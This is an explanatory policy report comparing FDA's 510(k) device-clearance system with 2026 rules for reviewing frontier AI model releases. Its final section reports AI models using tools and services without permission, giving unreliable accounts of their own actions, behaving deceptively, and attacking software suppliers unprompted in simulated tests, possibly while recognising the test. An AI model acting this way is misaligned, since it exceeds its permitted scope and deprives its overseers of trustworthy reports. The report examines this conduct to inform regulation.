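Question 4 is the novelty exclusion. It is narrower than Brunei's rule on first-time product features, because a new feature disqualifies a device only if it raises a significant new concern. The answer to Question 4 depends on how broadly the reviewer states the concern. A reviewer who asks only whether an artificial hip wears out too fast could treat one in which metal rubs against metal as familiar, because that concern applies to every artificial hip. A more specific concern, whether the joint releases metal into the patient's blood, is much more relevant to the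 metal hip.

FDA says it rarely refuses a device at question 4, even though new devices commonly differ from their predicates in technology. About 10% of its refusals are for a new intended use. This could mean that makers choose the right route or that FDA applies the test generously.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In 2014 FDA's main device review office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of 510(k)s. FDA has since drafted guidance on when a maker needs such data, as part of a plan to strengthen the program.

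Counting devices by review route also doesn't show clearly how many are new. FDA's device center counted 124 novel devices among its 2025 authorizations, according to its annual report. An approximate search by the consultancy Emergo by UL found only 27 De Novo grants and 41 original premarket approvals that year. FDA therefore seems to have counted some devices from other routes as novel, possibly including 510(k)s.

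### What the applicant signs

eCFR's *Information required in a premarket notification submission* requires every 510(k) to include a statement that the submitter believes all the information is truthful and accurate and that "no material fact has been omitted". The signatory states their position in the company and certifies "to the best of my knowledge", the same qualification that protects insurance officers in New York and Indiana. A 2015 version of FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement* requires the signatory to be a responsible person at the firm, not an outside consultant.

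The signatory vouches for the information in the application but does not certify that the device is safe or equivalent to an older device. FDA decides whether it is equivalent, and the maker cannot sell it until the agency issues a clearance order, even if the agency misses its review deadline.

The statement is most useful against concealment. If a maker knows that a prototype cracked in testing and leaves out the result, the signatory has made a false statement, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. But if nobody ran the test that would have revealed the crack, the statement can be true even though the device is dangerous.

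### How small changes add up

A 510(k) compares a device with its predicate, which FDA may have cleared by comparison with a still older device. Small differences can therefore accumulate. If each generation can be worse than the last by a fraction *d* without the tests detecting it, then after *n* generations:

failure rate = original rate × (1 + *d*)^*n*

Suppose that 2% of the original implants fail within five years, and that tests cannot detect a relative increase of 10% or less. The second generation could have a failure rate of 2.2% and still appear equivalent. After ten such steps the rate could reach 5.2%, more than two and a half times the original, although every comparison looked acceptable. This is the worst case, since makers also fix faults and many changes improve a device.

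A maker can also combine predicates. FDA's guidance gives the example of a dialysis catheter that takes the design of its tip from one older catheter and the part outside the body from another. FDA allows this if both older devices have the same intended use as the new one. It rejects a "split predicate", in which the maker borrows the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use. Even a permitted combination may never have been used in patients, and its parts may behave differently together.

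Surgical meshes have long chains of this kind. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 183 descendants to Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before 1976. It also examines the public evidence for the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants. Two predate the law, and the public summaries for six were missing from FDA's database. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and included no clinical data. FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but outside researchers could not check it.

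Devices with premarket approval also change in small steps, through applications called supplements. Emergo by UL counted 2,210 supplement approvals in 2025, or about 54 for every original approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that one additional supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious recalls. Some supplements may have been attempts to fix devices that already had problems, so the modifications did not necessarily cause the recalls.

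One remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as with the previous one. In the example above, a comparison with the original implant would show a large difference by the tenth generation, even if no comparison with the previous generation did. This requires good data on the original.

### The DePuy ASR hip

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold the ASR, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Makers promoted metal-on-metal hips partly because they seemed to wear less than hips with a plastic lining. But the metal surfaces could shed tiny particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and this damage became the most common reason for replacing the hips.

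Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR back through successive generations of predicates. They found 95 different devices, including many that FDA had never assessed for safety and effectiveness and some that surgeons had stopped using because of poor results. A hip that had failed in patients could therefore support the clearance of a new one decades later.

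Tracing the ASR's predicates shows how it reached the market but does not by itself explain why it failed. A long list of predicates may include many harmless parts. The most damaging finding is that the chain contained so little evidence from patients that following it further back did not lead to a device anyone had shown to be safe.

FDA had classified metal-on-metal hips as high-risk (class III), but it still let them use the 510(k) route. The 1976 law allowed this for class III devices of a type already on sale, until FDA required premarket approval for that type. From 2003 to 2007, FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices this way, according to a government audit described in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

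DePuy recalled its ASR hip implant in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted it in about 93,000 people worldwide. British registry data at the time showed that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle claims from some 8,000 US patients.

The problem went beyond one maker. More than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hips, most of them between 2003 and 2010, according to *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012). One type had a failure rate of nearly 50% at six years. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says people failed to appreciate how the new version of these hips differed from the old.

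According to UCSF (2013), Redberg wanted premarket approval and randomized trials for such devices, and pointed out that even premarket approval does not always involve a randomized trial. A trial might well have revealed a failure rate as high as the ASR's, since about 38 of 300 patients followed for five years would have needed another operation. But a trial that ended after one or two years could have missed most of those failures, and rare failures are hard to detect in a trial of any length. If a fault harms one patient in 1,000, a 300-patient trial has only a 26% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999^300).

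### What recall studies found

A recall can mean anything from a corrected label to the removal of an implant from sale. FDA's most serious category, Class I, is for faults with a reasonable chance of causing death or serious harm. (It has nothing to do with class I devices, which carry the least risk.)

Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. The FDA had cleared 80 of the recalled devices (71%) through 510(k), and another eight were exempt from review. Thirteen of the 80 belonged to class III, the class meant for premarket approval. The researchers suggested that a fuller review might have identified some of the risks sooner.

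Most devices take the 510(k) route, which makes the 71% figure less alarming than it sounds. In the government audit's figures for 2003 to 2007, 510(k)s made up about 99% of clearances and original approvals combined, or about 94% if supplements count as separate approvals. The periods do not match exactly, but 510(k) devices seem to have made up a smaller share of serious recalls than of clearances and approvals.

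Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) compared recalls of 510(k) devices with recalls of devices that had premarket approval, following 28,556 devices from FDA's databases for 2008 to 2017. Of the recalled devices, 97% had come through 510(k). But at any given time, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as a 510(k) device, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall.

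An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 9,800 devices go through 510(k) and 10% are recalled, while 200 get premarket approval and 27% are recalled. The 510(k) route then accounts for 980 of the 1,034 recalls, or 95%, despite its much lower recall rate.

These results do not show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous. The FDA reserves that route for products such as heart valves, where a small fault can kill. Doctors and manufacturers may also watch these products more closely and so find more faults. A fair test would assign similar devices to different routes, which neither study could do.

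The absolute risk of recall for 510(k) devices can be fairly low. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that makers recalled 197 (6.2%) of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices that FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023. Only 11 had a Class I recall. But recalls undercount harm if nobody connects an injury with the device, or if a fault takes years to appear.

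Kadakia and colleagues (2023) asked whether faults pass from a predicate to its descendants. They checked the predicates' records for 510(k) devices with Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021, and compared these devices with similar ones that had no such recall. More than 40% of the recalled devices had a predicate with a Class I recall. Having such a predicate was associated with roughly six times the risk of a Class I recall.

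That comparison is more useful for judging the equivalence test than each route's share of recalls, because all the devices in it took the same route. A new device may copy its predicate's faulty design, though some types of device may be prone to failure however well the maker designs them. In 2023 draft guidance, FDA only recommended that makers avoid predicates with design-related recalls, because the law still allows most recalled devices as predicates.

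### The proposal to replace 510(k)

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to review the 510(k) program. In July 2011 the institute's committee recommended replacing the program instead of modifying it. The committee reasoned that FDA had never systematically assessed the devices on sale in 1976, so equivalence to one of them, or to a later device cleared by comparison with them, could not establish that a device was safe and effective. It wanted a new system that combined review before launch with better monitoring afterwards, but it did not design one. It said it was not calling the devices already in use unsafe.

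FDA replied that it should keep the 510(k) route, though it was open to other proposals for improving the program. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, rejected the report outright, arguing that Congress should not give up a working program for an untested and unspecified replacement. AdvaMed's members benefited from quick clearance, but the report's proposal did have a real weakness in lacking a worked-out alternative.

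By the end of 2011, FDA had issued draft guidance on the equivalence test. FDAnews' *FDA Devises Flow Chart to Guide 510(k) Evaluations* (2011) reported that concerns about the program's future seemed to be over. The final guidance, issued in 2014, explained the existing test without making significant policy changes.

Sending every device through premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review, would overwhelm the agency. If only 5% of the 510(k)s from fiscal 2025 had needed premarket approval, FDA would have had about 298 such applications instead of 90. A more practical reform would require premarket approval for selected types of device, such as implants with little evidence from patients, and stop makers from using failed devices as predicates.

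### Approving changes in advance

Software makers update their products far more often than makers of hip implants do. A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k), so an update that took a week to write could be delayed about five months. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by giving FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application and can later make them without another submission.

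FDA finalized guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results each one must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, both individually and together

Suppose FDA clears software that looks for signs of stroke in adults' brain scans, along with a plan that lets the maker retrain it on new scans. The retrained software must still detect at least 90% of strokes and wrongly flag no more than 15% of healthy patients. The maker could immediately release an update that detects 92% and wrongly flags 12%, but not one that detects 94% and wrongly flags 18%. The plan doesn't cover a version for children, because the maker described a product for adults.

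The plan works like a flex band for insurance rates. FDA reviews the test protocol but does not review each update's test results before release. It therefore relies on the maker to run the tests honestly and on the test data to remain representative of the patients the software will be used on.

The law also limits accumulated change. If a maker later uses the device as a predicate, the new device must be compared with the version that FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. For updates within a plan, a fixed minimum score has a similar effect, since ten small declines cannot take the software below it. Developers who release successive versions of an AI model also have to choose between holding each version to a fixed standard and comparing it with the last release.

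About 107 authorized devices have such plans, according to Medtech Insight's *US Approvals Analysis*. One is PathAI's AISight Dx, which pathologists use to manage and view digital images of tissue. PathAI says its plan lets it add scanners, displays and file formats without a new 510(k), once each has passed the agreed tests. These changes are predictable, and their results are fairly easy to measure. A plan is harder to write for software that might gain abilities its maker did not foresee, because neither the maker nor FDA could specify the right tests in advance.

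## How AI rules now decide which model releases are reviewed

As of December 2026, an AI developer in the United States does not need a regulator's approval to release a new model. Federal officials review some models before release under a voluntary arrangement, and California requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to an expedited track, because a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than an earlier one.

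The rules differ in legal force and in what brings a model under them:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What brings a model under it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Voluntary | Cyber skills above a classified threshold | Government access for up to 30 days |
| SB 53 (California) | Law in force | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public report |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public report |
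| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law | The calendar, whatever the company releases | Annual audit |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Systemic risk, with less to do if the model resembles an earlier one | Risk assessment and report |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing specific to a model | Internal controls and an outside auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public report, with audits for larger companies |

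### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A model that finds such flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this procedure:

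1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.

3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

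4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners receive the model, although some press reports describe them as ending with the public release. If a developer gives the government access on 1 March, trusted partners could have the model by 31 March. The order sets no minimum time between then and the public release.

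An earlier draft set a 90-day review period. Industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). One early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, but the final order rules out using this procedure to create any mandatory license or clearance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

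The order does not use novelty as a test. A slightly changed version of a covered model would presumably still be above the threshold, and the order does not exempt models that resemble one the government has already examined. A model with an unprecedented ability in biology but ordinary cyber skills would fall outside the procedure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the procedure will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Under similar earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release.

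### The June interventions

The government also restricted models that summer by other means. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. The article is an opinion piece by a policy consultant who wants the government to publish its rules, but the Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

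Export controls normally restrict what a company can send or disclose to foreigners. Here they worked as a recall, because customers who already relied on the models lost access without warning. The government had published no criteria for shutting down the models and no procedure for reinstating them.

The staged release of GPT-5.6 was closer to an advance review. By early August, the government had approved access for around 100 organizations, but nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them. The release also left unclear when the review period starts, what would justify an extension, and what happens if the government does not finish in time.

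De Mooy thinks the developers cooperated because resisting would probably have hurt them more. A company that turns down a voluntary review still risks the government using export controls against it. Developers can legally release a model whenever they like, but doing so is risky if officials object.

She proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. This would work like the deemer provisions in US insurance law. She also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal and annual figures on how many models the government reviews and how long the reviews take.

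### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework that would fill in the details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed only that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry.

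The White House then previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that in September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy favored the largest companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

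A developer without access to the framework cannot easily tell whether its next model will qualify for review. De Mooy suggests publishing a simple screen while keeping the detailed tests classified. Export-control rules have similarly long listed the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that require a license. For AI, the screen could be a list of automated hacking abilities or an amount of training computation.

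Training computation is easy to measure, and developers know the amount before training starts. But they can design a model to stay just under a threshold, and better algorithms make models more capable with the same computation. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra computation by training it further on particular tasks. De Mooy therefore wants officials to use computation only to decide which models to look at, and to combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training.

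The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, because these centers do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

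It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Without them, officials could favor some companies over others for political reasons. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, warned that officials could use the trusted-partner role against companies in conflict with the administration. In one recent case, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

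### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, counting any later training. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

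The state does not approve the report, and the developer can release the model the day it publishes the report. This resembles US file-and-use, except that the developer publishes the report instead of filing it with a regulator. The law contains no numerical test for a substantial modification, so a developer that retrains a model to write better code must decide for itself whether the change is substantial enough to require a new report.

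SB 53 does not require a named officer to certify that a model is safe. It does forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The company is liable for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that California's law lets developers design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. Much still depends on how California implements it, including how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

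New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, including the report on new and substantially modified models. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The office that will oversee the act is part of the Department of Financial Services, which now also approves every increase in car insurance rates.

Illinois' SB 315 adds an annual audit. An auditor can find that a company has been ignoring its own safety rules, but if the audit takes place in January and the company releases a model in March, customers may have used that model for ten months before the next audit.

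### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks. Most leading US developers have agreed to do this by following the July 2025 *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but Meta declined to sign it.

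The code's safety chapter allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer works through these conditions separately for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control:

1. It needs a safe reference model. Normally, this is a model that has gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and whose report the EU's AI Office has received.

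2. It must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. A developer has this knowledge of its own models but rarely of a competitor's.

3. It must not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.

4. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks. The developer can disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

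5. It must know of no other difference between the models that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that type of risk. For example, a company might release a cheaper version of its chatbot that is no better at hacking than the original but much more persuasive. The company could skip the outside evaluation for cyberattacks but would still need one for harmful manipulation.

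The EU test resembles FDA's equivalence test for medical devices, with two important differences. First, an AI developer decides whether its own model qualifies, whereas FDA decides for devices. The developer must explain in its report why it used no outside evaluators, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree. Second, the EU test is based directly on whether dangerous capabilities have increased, so a model with an entirely new design could qualify if the developer had no reason to think the design increased the risk.

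### When companies repeat their own tests

Developers also have their own policies on when to test a model again, and they can change those policies without a regulator's permission. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed that way. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective computation, which takes into account better training methods as well as more computing power. Another was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

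Suppose each new version used 1.5 times the effective computation of the one before. The third version after a comprehensive assessment would use about 3.4 times as much as the assessed model (1.5³), and the fourth about 5.1 times as much. The fourth would trigger a new assessment even though it was only a modest step up from the third. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around periodic risk reports.

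The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as changes that make an earlier safety report out of date. For instance, if OpenAI published the weights of an existing model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, outsiders could remove its safeguards, and a report that relied on those safeguards would no longer apply. For minor updates, OpenAI repeats the process only if the model's capabilities increase unexpectedly.

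Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. As under the OpenAI policy, employees of the company that wants to release the model must judge whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

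### The White House accord

Six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

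- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports

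The accord's controls apply throughout training and deployment. It does not sort models, and a new release does not trigger a separate audit. The executives signed a promise about how their companies would behave in future, but nobody has to certify that a specific model meets a stated standard, the way an insurance officer certifies a particular policy.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards but did not choose a common auditor or testing method. The auditor's task is to check whether a company's controls operate "as intended". If the company's own standard is weak, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls worked even if the model was still dangerous.

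On 3 December administration officials met the companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards are due.

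The Cato Institute likes the accord's flexibility, including the companies' freedom to choose an auditor that has no government license. It also points out that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, so the accord could have legal consequences even though it is voluntary.

Its main objection is that the accord defines the companies' duties but not the government's powers. A company does not know which agency would decide whether its controls are "robust", or whether a favorable audit would protect it from legal action. It also does not know whether the penalty for failing would be a fine or an export-control ban like the one imposed on Anthropic. A new developer that never signed might face no consequences under the accord, unless courts came to treat the accord's terms as standard industry practice.

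### The FRONTIER Act and other proposals

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. It sets duties by the size of the developer, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report serious safety incidents |
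| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; register; report catastrophic risks |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a government-licensed verifier to assess the company's safety measures continuously |

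Computation used to substantially modify a model counts toward the threshold. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and substantially modified it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the modified model would be a frontier model even though the original was not. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification.

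The verifier would judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough that its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding.

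Each order would have to explain its basis and what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had no comparable published procedure in June 2026. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though it might not prevent an export-control order on other grounds.

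As drafted, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including transparency reports and independent audits. That provision is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 proposal, would instead sort models by how dangerous they are. The government would set hazard levels modeled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and each level would require its own safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. A familiar model with dangerous abilities would face stricter rules than a novel but harmless one.

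Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, so a developer could face extra scrutiny for how it built a model as well as for how much computation it used.

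## Could novelty and attestation sort frontier AI releases?

A novelty test alone would sort frontier AI releases badly. In 2026 it could have put GPT-6.1 Astra on the fast track as a minor upgrade, although OpenAI abandoned that model after it failed the company's own tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer and users intend. Signed statements could help if they covered facts an outsider can check, but nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe.

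### Four novelty rules

A regulator could treat a release as new if it meets one of these conditions:

1. The developer used much more computation to train it than to train its predecessor.
2. It starts a new model line.
3. It scores at least 3 points higher than an earlier model on an index of capabilities.
4. It is the developer's first release to reach a given level of risk.

The table applies each rule to seven models from 2026. It counts a change in the first number of a model's name as a new line, so GPT-6 is new and GPT-6.1 is a point upgrade. "Unknown" marks answers that the evidence does not settle.

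| Model | Much more computation | New line | 3 points higher on Epoch AI's index | New risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | No | Unknown | None known |
| Claude Opus 5 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Yes | Yes or no, depending on the comparison | Yes, in cybersecurity |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
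| GPT-6.1 Astra (never released) | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | No | Unknown | Yes, in AI self-improvement |

Fable and Mythos share a row because they are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable has strong protections against misuse, and organizations must apply to use Mythos, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains for the later 5.2 versions. All four rules depend only on the model, but the safeguards and the choice of customers also affect the risk. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, it found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If OpenAI opened it to everyone, the danger would increase sharply, but none of the four rules would require a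 new review.

Computation is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold like California's does little to separate new models from familiar ones. Once a model is over the threshold, every update to it is too. A regulator would have to measure the increase in computation since the last full review.

A computation rule would also miss small but dangerous models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, apply stricter standards to papers on large models and, as a backstop, to any paper that reports a test for dangerous abilities, whatever the model's size. A regulator adopting this rule would have to require the tests for every release, because developers could otherwise avoid review by not running them.

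### The index rule gives two answers for GPT-6 Astra

The research organization Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four for each model, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. Suppose that a gain of 3 points or more means full review:

| Astra compared with | Score | Astra's gain | Track |
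|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model from April | 162 | 5 | Full |
| Claude Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra | 165 | 2 | Expedited |

As with the travel policy in Brunei, the answer depends on whether "new" means new to the firm or new to the market. Comparison with a rival's product is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than it is for a travel policy. The rival model, Fable 5.1, had been on sale for only two days, and even a long safe record for it would not show how Astra behaves.

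The scores are also imprecise. For four earlier models listed by Epoch AI, the range with a 90% chance of containing the true score is about three to five points wide. If each model's score has a margin of error of 2 points either way, and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a margin of about 2.8 points. Astra's gain would then be 2.2 to 7.8 points over the April model and −0.8 to 4.8 points over Fable 5.1. Both ranges include 3, so neither answer in the table is certain.

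Three points is not much progress either. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a 3-point gain takes about 11 weeks. A developer that kept pace and released a model every ten weeks would gain about 2.7 points each time. If the regulator compared each release only with the one before, none would get a full review, and the small changes would accumulate as they do in medical devices.

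The choice of index also matters. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published three versions of its index within about a week of Astra's launch. Astra was 5 points behind Fable 5.1 on the first, 2 behind on the second and level on the third, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. In revising the index, the firm dropped a test that had become too easy and raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45% so that models could not do well by memorizing answers. On the third version, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released between its April model and Astra.

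Users can also set how much effort a model puts into a task. In November, Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals at a lower one, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by the AI commentator thezvi. A regulator using an index would have to specify the version, the effort setting and the comparison model in advance.

### What GPT-6.1 Astra implies for sorting by model line

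OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It could use outside tools or services without asking, even when this might be unsafe, and it gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

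A rule based on model lines would have expedited this release. A capability index might not have helped, because the fault was in how the model used its abilities. The improvement and the fault may be connected. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

The reported deceptive behavior of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can get worse between point releases, so a fast track cannot skip alignment tests because the previous version passed. OpenAI also could not have sought an exemption by pointing to one harmless-looking change, because it still had to investigate the cause, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI found the problem itself, so the case does not show that a regulator would have found it.

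Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute also found differences between point releases. The institute gave OpenAI's models simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded how often they attacked software suppliers without permission. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognized the simulation.

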